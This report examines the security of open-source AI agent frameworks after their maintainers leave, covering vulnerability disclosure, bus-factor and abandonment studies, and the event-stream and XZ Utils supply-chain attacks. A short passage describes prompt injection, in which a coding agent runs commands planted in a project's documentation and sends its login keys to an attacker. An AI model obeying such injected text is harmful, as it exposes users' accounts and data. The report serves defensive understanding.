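# Security of open-source AI agent frameworks after their maintainers leave

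## How agent frameworks are maintained and what leaves with a maintainer

An agent framework is software that lets a language model act on a computer through tools such as a command line, files, a web browser or online accounts. The term covers both toolkits for building agents and ready-made agents that a person installs and talks to. Many of these frameworks are open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. Only the maintainers, often one person or the staff of one small company, can accept those changes or publish a new version under the project's name. When they leave, installed copies keep running with the same access as before, and there may be nobody to fix the flaws that researchers find.

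### One request, step by step

A language model only produces text, and the framework turns that text into actions. Suppose a user types, "Find the invoice that came by email this morning, save it in my accounts folder and put the due date in my calendar." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for handling such a request. The framework first assembles a list of messages for the model, containing the request, stored notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured call to one tool, here a search of the mailbox. The framework runs the search, adds the text of the email to the list and sends the longer list back. The model next returns a call to run a shell command that moves the attachment into the right folder, and then a call to the calendar service. The loop ends when the model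 signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

For this small errand, the framework needed a login for the mailbox, permission to run commands and write files as the user, a token for the calendar account and a paid key for the model. It keeps most of these afterwards. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, stores messaging and model credentials in files under the user's home directory. In May 2026, its default for a single trusted user was to run commands on the host machine without asking for approval. Its developers defend this default in their documentation as intentional.

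Users also extend their agents with plugins, which are programs that add new tools, and with skills, which are written instructions that sometimes come with programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills. The author of any skill may also stop maintaining it, so an agent with an active maintainer can still depend on abandoned code.

### From a private report to an updated machine

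Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the part of the framework that saves attachments. The code accepts a file name that contains a path, so an email with a specially named attachment can overwrite any file the user owns. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* describes the usual procedure, which begins with a private message to the project.

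Someone at the project has to read each vulnerability report. OpenSSF asks projects to acknowledge a report within one or two days, and OpenClaw promises a first response to critical reports within 24 hours. Even maintainers who are still present can miss a report, because GitHub does not by default notify them when one arrives through its private form, according to its guide *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*.

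The next step is triage, in which someone who knows the code reproduces the problem and decides whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or intended behaviour. For agents, that decision depends heavily on what the designers meant to allow. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, usually close reports that show only that the model was misled, without any bypass of an access check or sandbox. A newcomer who does not know the designers' intent could dismiss a real vulnerability or spend weeks on a harmless report.

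If the flaw is real, the researcher and the maintainers agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy in which to prepare a fix. The longest default embargo among the groups OpenSSF surveys is 90 days. The coordination centre CERT/CC publishes the flaw after 45 days, with few exceptions, even if no fix exists. Only a maintainer can merge the patch into the official code, though any competent programmer can write it.

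Merging a fix changes only the source code. Many users install from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) where programs download packages by name. These users don't get the fix until someone with release rights, meaning the accounts, tokens and keys for publishing under the project's name, uploads a corrected version.

The maintainer then publishes a security advisory, which describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. It usually includes a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability. On GitHub, the advisory also triggers automatic alerts to developers whose projects include the package. Some projects release the fix without an advisory. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 practitioners, points out that a company that relies on public vulnerability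 databases will not notice such a fix.

Finally, users have to install the new version, and this step is slow even when all the others go well. Mens and Decan (2024), in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges*, cite a study in which Python projects took seven months to stop using a vulnerable version of a package.

When a sole maintainer disappears, nobody is left to acknowledge a vulnerability report, merge a fix, release it or publish the project's own advisory. The researcher can still publicise the flaw. They can obtain a CVE number from MITRE, which administers the scheme and assigns numbers for open-source projects when no other body will. They can also go public after a reasonable wait, which *How to report a security issue in an open source project* puts at one to six months. OpenSSF sensibly favours disclosure even without a patch, because attackers can find an unpublished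 flaw too, but users then get a public description of the flaw without an official fix. OpenSSF also recommends that at least two people hold permission to create advisories. The second person can then warn users, but cannot ship a fix without release rights as well.

### What a departure can remove

When a maintainer leaves an agent framework, their knowledge of the code may be hard to replace, even though the code is public. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of components between the user's words and the machine. Separate components build the prompt, parse the model's reply, choose the tool, load skills, write to memory and check permissions. The agent can be unsafe even if each component is correct, for example if a skill's setup program runs before the permission check. A newcomer therefore has to learn how the components rely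 on one another, which the departing maintainer may never have written down. A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose loss would leave it unable to continue.

A volunteer who understands the code but has no right to publish releases under the project's name can still fix a flaw in a fork, a copy developed separately from the original. The fork needs its own name in the registry, and machines that installed the original will keep checking for updates under the old name. The fix therefore reaches only users who hear about the fork and decide to trust it.

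A project can lose its security contact without any visible sign, because the mailbox still accepts messages when nobody reads them. A researcher reporting a vulnerability cannot tell whether the maintainer is busy or has left, and has to wait weeks to find out.

A maintainer's registry account can pass to a stranger if its email address is on a domain the maintainer rents by the year. Once the maintainer stops paying, anyone can buy the domain, set up a mail server and request a password reset. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* recounts that in 2022 an attacker bought the domain behind ctx, a Python package, and used it to deliver malware. Since June 2025 PyPI has stopped trusting email addresses whose domains are expiring, more than 1,800 of them by that August, according to its *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). PyPI also requires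 a second login factor on every account active since the start of 2024, but this doesn't cover accounts unused since then, including those of maintainers who left earlier. The domain checks also miss domains that change hands without expiring.

When a maintainer leaves, users are least likely to notice the loss of authority to declare a version unsafe. On PyPI, a project can yank a release, which makes installers skip it unless a user requests that exact version. PyPI (2025) also gives each project a status that installers can read. "Archived" means that no updates will come, and PyPI then refuses new uploads, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that users can still install the package. "Quarantined" blocks installation, and PyPI gives malware as the typical reason. A project with no declared status counts as active, so installers cannot use the status to distinguish a project whose maintainer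 left without declaring one from a project that is still maintained. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers*, the common standard, lets each registry decide who may change a status.

### Five kinds of departure

How much of this a project loses depends on the manner of leaving.

| Kind of departure | What happens | Who holds release rights afterwards | What a researcher with a new flaw finds |
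|---|---|---|---|
| Silent abandonment | Work stops without notice | The absent maintainer | No answer |
| Announced shutdown | The owner declares the end of maintenance | The owner, who no longer uses them | A notice, and often a read-only repository |
| Handover | The maintainer passes the project to someone else | The successor, sometimes alongside the old maintainer | A reply from a person users may not know |
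| Hiring or acquisition | A company employs the maintainer or buys the project's owner | The maintainer, now with another job, or the buyer | A reply, if the company gives the work priority |
| Split among founders | The maintainers part and continue separately | One side, or different sides for the code and the package name | Two projects that may share the flaw |

Announcing a shutdown lets users know that a project is no longer maintained, but archiving its repository can also prevent others from helping. According to GitHub's *Archiving repositories*, archiving makes the code, issues, pull requests, releases and list of people with access read-only. Outsiders can then only fork or star the project. The owner can unarchive the repository, and must do so before adding a new maintainer. Archiving a package on PyPI is a separate step, so an owner may do one and forget the other.

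A handover leaves every step of the response procedure in place, but it can still be the most dangerous of the five. Mens and Decan cite event-stream in 2018 and XZ Utils in 2024, whose maintainers passed control to people who then planted malicious code. Users had no reason to be alarmed because new versions kept arriving under the same name.

Hiring and acquisition are harder to judge from outside. The company may bring a security team, or it may want the maintainer for other work. In the bad case, called corporate capture, one company controls a project's direction, staff or release rights while its interests differ from those of the users. Practitioners interviewed by Yang and colleagues worried about projects controlled by a single company because the owner can change the licence terms on its own. These categories also overlap in practice. For example, a company may buy a project, keep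 it going for a year and then shut it down.

### Why the same flaw can do more harm in an agent

If the attachment flaw were in an ordinary library that a photo website uses to store uploads, the website's developer would decide what the program could access, and a careful developer would limit it to one folder. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with ready-made agents, which run with the full privileges of the person who launches them and have no internal barrier to contain a fault in one component. The bugs they describe are familiar, but they differ in "the authority behind them". An overwritten file could hold the agent's own settings, and any file the agent can read could hold the keys to the user's mail, calendar and chat accounts.

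An agent reads text from strangers as part of its normal work. That text goes into the same list of messages as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email or a web page and hope that the model follows them, a technique known as prompt injection.

 

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent with shell access and login keys in its environment. An attacker places suggested commands in a project's documentation. The agent runs them while analysing the project, and the commands send the keys to the attacker's server, although no component has malfunctioned.

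Maintainers cannot patch prompt injection away, but they can repair the checks that limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Those repairs stop when the maintainers leave. Attackers can also use malicious text to reach old flaws, and an email may be enough to reach a vulnerable component on a machine that accepts no connections from the internet.

Plugins add to the risk, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells users to treat them as trusted code because they run inside the agent's own process. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and Wang (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and flagged 26.1% as having at least one vulnerability. Their detector had a precision of 86.7%, so about 13% of the flagged skills were probably false alarms, and a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. The share is still high for code that may inherit access to a user's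 accounts.

The volume of repair work also matters. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories for that project by April 2026. OpenClaw attracts unusual scrutiny, so this count is a poor guide to the typical framework, but a project with few advisories may have few people looking for vulnerabilities.

An agent is not always more dangerous than a library. The XZ Utils backdoor, for example, was in a compression package and allowed remote code execution. Users can also limit what an agent can access. A sandbox confines a program to chosen files and network addresses, and narrow permissions withhold accounts that a task does not need. If the invoice agent could write only to the accounts folder, the attachment flaw could do little damage outside it. Nvidia's NemoClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues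 tested, runs the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic.

Pirch and colleagues found that several such protections in the four agents failed against attackers with modest abilities. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code that confines shell commands but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, which need separate rules. Tight limits also make agents less useful, since the access an agent needs changes with each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats guaranteeing least privilege, where an agent gets only the access each task requires, as an open problem.

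A container or separate operating system user account that restricts an agent continues to receive fixes from other people after the agent's maintainer leaves, but a permission check inside the agent keeps any security holes it had at the last release.

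## What studies of maintainer loss have measured

Most of the evidence on maintainer loss comes from ordinary open-source software, because agent frameworks are too new to have a long record. Researchers work from the commit history, the public log of who changed which file and when. From it they infer who knew the code, when those people left and whether anyone replaced them. They can rarely see who held a project's passwords or who read its security mailbox. The results are good evidence that projects often lose everyone who knows the code well, but weak evidence on how quickly anyone fixes a vulnerability afterwards.

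### Computing a bus factor from commit history

To estimate a bus factor, researchers first have to decide who knows each file well enough to maintain it. The two largest studies of maintainer loss use a method that Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) proposed in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. It gives each developer a degree-of-authorship (DOA) score for every file they have changed:

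DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC (acceptances) is the number of changes everyone else has made to it. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by others lower a developer's score the most. The weights come from earlier experiments by other researchers.

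A developer counts as an author of a file only if their score is at least 3.293, the constant in the formula, and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after checking 120 files by hand against a record of who last edited each line. Of the developers who met both thresholds, 64% had edited the most lines in their file and 91% were among the top three.

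Suppose the file that saves email attachments in an agent framework has had 15 changes, 10 by its creator and 5 by a colleague. The creator's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 ln 6, or about 5.46. The colleague's is 3.293 + 0.164 × 5 − 0.321 ln 11, or about 3.34. The colleague's score is just above the fixed threshold but is only 61% of the creator's, so the creator is the file's only author. If the colleague made four more changes and the creator made none, both would count as authors.

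The algorithm then simulates departures by removing the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the bus factor. In a project of 100 files where one developer is the sole author of 60, the bus factor is one, even if 20 other people wrote the remaining 40.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects and found that 65% had a bus factor of one or two. They then asked the developers of 67 projects whether the results were right. Developers agreed at least partly with the list of main authors in 84% of the valid answers, but with the bus factor in only 53%.

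Marco Tulio Valente, who helped develop the Avelino method, later helped compare it and two other algorithms with developers' own answers for 35 projects. *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) found the Avelino method and one of the others very accurate, especially when the bus factor was small. The test probably favoured the Avelino method a little, because for 20 of the 35 projects the answer treated as correct came from developers who had seen the method's estimate and agreed with it.

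The result also depends heavily on which files the researchers include. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of installation recipes that outsiders had contributed, and 2 when they excluded the recipes. An agent framework that keeps hundreds of contributed plugins in its main repository could look similarly safe even if only one or two people understand the code that checks permissions.

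### Knowing the code and being able to publish it

People can be essential to a project without writing much of its code. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a senior engineer who reviews changes and joins discussions but rarely commits anything. An algorithm that uses only the commit history would miss this person. The researchers added code reviews and meetings to the calculation and gave older contributions less weight. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, this gave slightly better results than the Avelino method. The correction would be most useful for open-source projects, but it is hard to apply there because outsiders usually can't see a project's meetings or private chats.

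For vulnerability response, a more serious gap is that the commit history does not show who has release rights. Suppose five developers have each written a fifth of an agent framework, but only one has the token for publishing it on PyPI. The algorithm gives a bus factor of three. Yet if the token holder leaves, the other four can write a fix for the attachment flaw but can't publish it under the project's name. In other cases, the algorithm can overstate the risk. A project may lose the author of most of its files and keep someone who has written almost nothing but can publish a volunteer's patch.

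The bug-finding tool FindBugs depended heavily on its project leader. Ferreira and colleagues quote a 2016 message from its mailing list that declared the project dead "in its current form". People still wanted to work on it, but the leader had not responded for a year, despite contributors' many requests for help by email and in public.

### How often projects lose their key developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, looked for projects that had lost every developer in their bus-factor group. They started with the 500 projects with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in each of six programming languages and kept 1,932 after removing those with too little history, among others. They recalculated the bus factor for each year of a project's life and counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year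 before the project's latest one. They counted a project as surviving if a new developer later wrote enough of the code to join the group.

Of the 1,932 projects, 57% had a bus factor of one. All the key developers had left at least once in 315 projects (16%), and 128 of those (41%) survived. About 59% of the losses came in the first two years of development, which is worrying for software as young as most agent frameworks.

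In 86% of the surviving projects, a single new developer rescued the project, so these projects usually depended on one person again. In about half of the surviving projects, all the rescuers had contributed before the loss, while the rest relied at least partly on newcomers. Just over half of the rescuers who explained their motives said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves.

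Twenty-seven rescuers answered the survey's question about obstacles. Lack of time was the most common complaint, but five named the difficulty of getting access to the main repository, in most cases because the maintainers were absent or had abandoned the project. The survey covered only people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who wanted to help but gave up because nobody could give them access. The definition of survival also does not depend on a rescuer's motives, so a project taken over by a hostile successor, like the one at XZ Utils, would count as surviving once the successor had written enough of the code.

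Five years later, *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects. Its full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue, but its results suggest that the loss is critical.

| | 2019 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| How the researchers chose them | Among the 500 most-starred in one of six languages | At least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
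| Lost all key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that gained a new key developer | 41% | 27% |
| Age of survivors at the time of the loss | Younger than non-survivors | Older than non-survivors |

Nourry and colleagues conclude that most projects depend on one core developer, that projects commonly lose this person, and that most projects do not recover. Their paper uses the word "myth" only in its title.

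Part of the difference between the two studies comes from popularity, because a project with thousands of users is more likely to have one who needs it enough to take over. The definition of a departure probably matters just as much. Taken literally, the 2019 rule means that no loss is counted if a project's only developer stops and nobody touches the code again, because the developer's last commit is then also the project's latest. The figures fit this reading. Even the projects that never recovered had a median of 126 later commits, all from minor contributors. (Someone could evidently still merge changes there, which is another sign that authors and maintainers are not the same people.) Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no commits for a year as having left, so their total includes projects where all commits stopped. The 2019 study also excluded projects whose owners had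 labelled them as unmaintained.

The 16% is therefore likely too low, even for popular projects. The 90% is closer to the share of ordinary projects whose key developers have all stopped for at least a year at some point, and some of those developers come back. Nourry and colleagues cite earlier research on 18 projects in which core developers who left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Their 27% recovery figure may be too high, because it seems to include projects that recovered once and then lost their developers again.

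Jabrayilzade and colleagues point out that a project may lose its developers because it is at the end of its life and nobody needs it any more. If its users have moved on, the loss does little harm. For an agent framework, the danger comes from copies that people still run, but both studies measured commits, and neither checked whether anyone was still using the software.

### Recognising an abandoned package

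Estimates of how much software is abandoned vary widely with the definition. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counts a package as abandoned after 12 months without a release. By this rule, about 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages (62%) were abandoned. According to the paper, the rule overestimates abandonment because many npm packages are only a few lines long and may never need another version. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about one in four libraries in Maven, the Java registry, does not survive beyond the year of its creation.

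Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) used much stricter rules in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*. They studied 28,100 packages that had each reached at least 10,000 downloads in a month between 2015 and 2020. A package counted as abandoned if its maintainers had given explicit notice, by archiving the repository or placing a badge or statement on the project's front page. It also counted if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years with none. The researchers tried looser versions, but allowing even three commits a year included too many finished packages that still had occasional maintenance.

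By these rules, 4,108 packages (15%) became abandoned within six years. The true share is probably higher, because the method could detect silent abandonment only in the middle two years of the period. The gap between 15% and 62% also reflects the choice of packages, since most of npm's packages have few users. Popular packages were no less likely to be abandoned in either study. In Miller and colleagues' study, abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars as the others.

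Version lag, a common measure of risk, is the distance between the installed version of a package and the newest one. Once a project stops publishing, its last release always has a lag of zero, so a developer who checks only whether packages are up to date can miss that one has been abandoned. In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) built a score to detect abandoned packages and tested it on 11,047 packages in the Linux distribution Debian.

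The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines recent development (55%), the handling of proposed changes (35%) and public information such as stars and archived status (10%). The development part is

S = min(1, λₑ / λ_b) × e^(−t/180)

where λ_b is the rate of substantial commits in a 24-month baseline period, λₑ is the rate in the following 18 months, and t is the number of days since the last such commit. Suppose an agent framework has slowed to half its earlier rate and received its last commit 180 days ago. It scores 0.5 × e^(−1), or about 0.18. Panter and Eisty call a package high-risk if its total score is below 0.40.

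Of the 9,918 packages that looked safe by version lag, 62.2% were high-risk by this score. The rate was lower among packages with a large lag, at 17.7%, because a large lag usually means the original developers are still publishing new versions. A security team that treats "up to date" as "safe" would therefore worry about many maintained projects and overlook the abandoned ones.

Panter and Eisty use "high-risk" to mean inactive, and they did not measure known vulnerabilities. To check their score, they calculated it without the information on which repositories their owners had archived. 90.9% of the archived repositories came out as high-risk, but so did 55.3% of the rest. Some of that 55.3% must be projects that their owners left without archiving, and others are probably finished software that works well. The score can't reliably separate the two. Debian has its own package maintainers,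 who can patch a program after its original developers leave, but people who install an agent directly from npm or PyPI usually have nobody to do this.

### What users do about abandonment

Miller and colleagues also examined how developers who depended on abandoned packages reacted. They estimate that about 283,000 public GitHub projects depended directly on one of the 4,108 packages when its maintenance ended, and about 78,000 of those projects were still under development. The totals leave out private code and projects that relied on an abandoned package only through another package. Many more developers adopted the packages after they were abandoned.

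In a sample of 2,288 exposed projects that were still active, only 18% removed the abandoned package, taking 13.5 months on average. In a similar sample of projects where a developer had to act to install a security patch, 44% did so, after an average of 8.5 months. Automatic updates would have delivered the patch immediately in 70% of all cases, but they don't help with an abandoned package, because there is no new version to fetch. Projects with tools that automate dependency updates were not detectably more likely to remove an abandoned package.

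At any given time, developers were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package if its maintainers had announced the end of maintenance (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The notice may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers controlled for differences between the dependent projects but not between the packages. For example, a maintainer who writes a notice may also recommend a replacement. Still, posting a notice takes a departing maintainer little effort. Lange (2026), a security architect at the software company SAP, has outlined how maintainers could record forks in a form that programs can read, which would help users find a maintained copy.

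Some of the developers who did nothing may have made a sensible choice. Miller, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 open-source maintainers for *Designing Abandabot* and identified four things that determine how much an abandoned dependency matters to a project:

- how deeply the project's code relies on it
- whether good alternatives exist
- how important its function is
- how likely outside changes are to force the project to act

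Panter and Eisty then built a classifier, based on a language model, that predicts which abandoned packages a project's developers would care about, so that a warning tool can leave out the rest. They tested it with 124 other maintainers. They report a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, compared with 0.68 without information about the project.

Such a tool would be useful, but its criteria don't fully suit agent frameworks. All four concern the effect on the developer's own project, and none directly covers what the package can access on a user's machine. A small connector that holds the token for a mailbox might rank low because it is easy to replace and seldom used, but a flaw in it could expose all of the user's mail.

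### Active development and security fixes

Studies that define survival by commits would rate a project as healthy if it adds features every week, even if nobody reads its vulnerability reports. They would rate a project with no commits for two years as abandoned, although its maintainer may still read those reports and ship a fix within a day.

Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, reviewed 25 popular open-source AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025 and found that many were active but poorly prepared for vulnerability reports. Alpha-Omega, a programme that supports open-source security, funded the review. The sample included the agents AutoGPT and AgentGPT, the framework LangChain and the agent-building tool Flowise, though many of the others were tools for training models. The reviewers judged 21 projects active, two partly inactive and two entirely inactive.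 Sixteen of the 25 had no security policy, the document that explains how to report a vulnerability, so at least 12 active projects lacked one.

Twenty projects also used packages with known vulnerabilities, and five of them had 100 or more such packages. No project in the sample had consistently reviewed all proposed changes over a long period. Korczynski and Korczynski spent only four hours manually reviewing each project and found 10 vulnerabilities specific to AI software across the sample, including several that allowed prompt injection. The sample is small, and some of these projects have probably improved since. But a researcher who found a flaw in one of them could have had no private way to reach its developers, even if there were plenty of them.

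Developers who have not left can also be away for longer than an embargo lasts. In their 2019 study, Avelino and colleagues chose their one-year limit by measuring the gaps between each key developer's commits. They found that 62% of these developers had at least one gap longer than three months, roughly the 90 days that many researchers wait before publishing a flaw. These developers may still have been answering email, but commit history can't confirm it. Rescue can take even longer, since in 36% of the surviving projects the new key developer arrived more than a year after the loss.

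There is some evidence that turnover slows repairs. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 174 projects in which those with higher turnover among core developers tended to fix bugs more slowly. *What About Our Bug?* analyzed 30,340 bug reports across 500 heavily used npm packages and found that the median project had responded to 70% of its reports. Both studies cover bugs in general, so their results may not hold for vulnerabilities, which maintainers may treat as more urgent or find harder to fix.

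Research on vulnerabilities has concentrated on packages that get a fix. Mens and Decan describe a study of npm in which maintainers usually fixed vulnerabilities soon after discovery, but many dependent packages took a long time to adopt the fixes. One of the main reasons was that intermediate packages in the dependency chain had no active maintainer. An abandoned agent framework can cause the same problem if it requires an old version of a library, because its users then keep the vulnerable version even after the library's maintainers release a fix. Mens and Decan recommend that volunteer organisations take over abandoned packages, but they give no figures for how fast such groups deliver security fixes.

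None of these studies measures how long a known vulnerability stays unfixed in a package whose maintainers have left. The usual data make this difficult. For their comparison with security patches, for instance, Miller and colleagues selected 442 packages that had released a fix. That was the right choice for studying how users respond, but it excludes every vulnerability that nobody fixed. Abandoned packages may also have few recorded vulnerabilities, since researchers may not bother to examine them. A direct study would have to start with vulnerabilities reported after the last person with release rights had left, and count the days until a fixed version appeared under the original name, which for many of them might never happen.

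## How event-stream and XZ Utils passed to attackers

When a project recovers from losing its key developers, a single volunteer has usually taken over. That volunteer was an attacker at event-stream in 2018 and at XZ Utils in 2024. Neither project is an agent framework, but a framework with one tired maintainer could pass to an attacker in the same way.

### event-stream: a package its author no longer used

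event-stream is a small JavaScript package that helps programs process data piece by piece as it arrives. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had published hundreds of packages on npm and no longer used this one. For a couple of years it had received only cosmetic changes to its documentation, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*, an early report by a security company. But more than 1,500 other packages still depended on it, and Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, put its downloads at about two million a week.

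In August or early September 2018, someone using the name right9ctrl offered to help Tarr with the package. They proposed adding a function that another user had asked about in 2015 and that Tarr had said would be welcome. Tarr accepted and gave them full publishing rights on npm. right9ctrl began with harmless work such as updating dependencies and improving the examples.

On 9 September, right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6, which depended on a new package, flatmap-stream, for the promised function. They also published a version 4.0.0 without the dependency, so anyone who read only the newest code would have found nothing odd. Many projects had configured npm to accept any compatible update to version 3.3.5, so they received 3.3.6. On 5 October, a new release of flatmap-stream contained hidden code, and npm delivered that automatically too.

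The code did nothing on most machines because it targeted only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built a new version of their app, the hidden code became part of it. On users' devices, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay at first denied that any affected version had reached the public, but it later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

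Snyk's count of eight million event-stream downloads in two and a half months is a poor measure of harm. It includes almost a month before the malicious code existed, and the code did nothing outside Copay. Arvanitis and colleagues report that the attack directly affected several users.

The first visible sign came on 29 October, when a developer reported an unexpected warning in another JavaScript tool. The warning appeared because the hidden code had called an outdated encryption function. On 20 November, a different user recognised the attack and reported it publicly. npm's security team learned of it on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious code became available. The team removed the malicious versions and took ownership of event-stream. Microsoft's *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* describes similar blocks in the company's own developer tools.

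Arvanitis and colleagues considered which common defences would have worked. Scanners for known vulnerabilities could not have helped, because nobody had yet reported this one. Running the package in a test environment would probably have missed the malicious code, which ran only inside Copay. Restricting what that one library could do would probably have worked, since a function that transforms data does not need to write files. Plugins that run inside an agent's own process lack this protection.

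Tarr explained the handover in a *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He had written the package for fun and to learn, and got nothing from maintaining it. He had shared publishing rights before, as many npm developers did, and right9ctrl had looked like someone who wanted to help. People happily share code, he wrote, but "no one wants to share the responsibility for maintaining that code". He suggested that users either pay maintainers or help maintain the packages they depend on. Both ideas would reduce the number of neglected packages, but the second does not help a maintainer recognise a dishonest volunteer, because right9ctrl also appeared to be helping with maintenance.

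The blame also does not belong to Tarr alone. The analysis *stamping on eventstream* treats the incident as a system failure and warns against looking for a single root cause. For instance, CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* points out that npm did not require a published package to match its public source code. The flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked harmless, and only the copy on npm had the extra code.

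### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools with a library called liblzma. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it as an unpaid hobby since 2009, alone for most of that time. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed how Collin lost control of it in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

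An account named Jia Tan sent its first patch, a small settings file for text editors, on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and Collin had merged four of them by 22 April 2022. That day an account named Jigar Kumar began posting complaints that the project was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delay, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

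The complaints got harsher in June. Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and accused Collin of losing interest. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, then urged him to hand over at least one version of the software, because "the community desires more". On 29 June, Collin told the list that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

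Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. They probably belonged to false identities that the attacker created. It's less clear how much the pressure changed the outcome, since Jia Tan was already helping Collin in private and Collin badly needed help.

The transfer of control took many months. In November 2022, Collin changed the address for bug reports so that messages reached both him and Jia Tan. By 30 December, Jia Tan could merge changes directly. Cox dates the first release that Jia Tan built to March 2023, though Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, put it in December 2022. Jia Tan also became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to GitHub, where they controlled it.

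Almost everything Jia Tan did was useful, or at least harmless. Przymus and Durieux examined the project's commits and messages and found only eight malicious commits, all from 2024. Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code by volume. This work needs little expertise and attracts little scrutiny, but it kept the account visibly active. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches from the account across multiple GitHub projects.

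On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released XZ Utils 5.6.0 with a backdoor (CVE-2024-3094). Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March with a revised backdoor. On affected Linux systems, anyone holding the attacker's secret key could run commands on a server through SSH, the standard service for remote logins, without logging in. SSH does not itself use liblzma, the XZ Utils library, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified their SSH servers in a way that loaded it indirectly.

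Many distributions built XZ Utils from release archives, which hold the source code the maintainer prepares for each version, rather than from the public repository. These archives routinely contain generated files that are missing from the repository, so a difference between the two raised no suspicion. Jia Tan put the part that activated the backdoor only in the archives. The repository held the rest, disguised as test data. Collin's page on the incident, *xz backdoor* (2024), describes those files as harmless without the activating part. Someone who read every change in the repository would therefore not have seen the whole attack.

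Jia Tan then pressed distributions to adopt the new version, emailing a Fedora developer and later filing a request with Ubuntu. Another account with no other presence online asked Debian to update.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed around this time that SSH logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen odd errors from a memory-checking tool. He traced both problems to liblzma and at first suspected Debian's own package, then found the backdoor in the project's official archives. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published the finding the next day.

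### What a second reviewer could have seen

| | event-stream | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker earned trust | An offer of help with a function that users wanted | More than a year of patches, reviews and private help |
| Pressure on the maintainer | None that Tarr mentions | Repeated public complaints, probably from false accounts |
| What the public repository lacked | The hidden code in flatmap-stream | The part that activated the backdoor |
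| From malicious release to public warning | 46 days | 34 days |
| First clue | A warning about an outdated function | Slow logins and memory errors |

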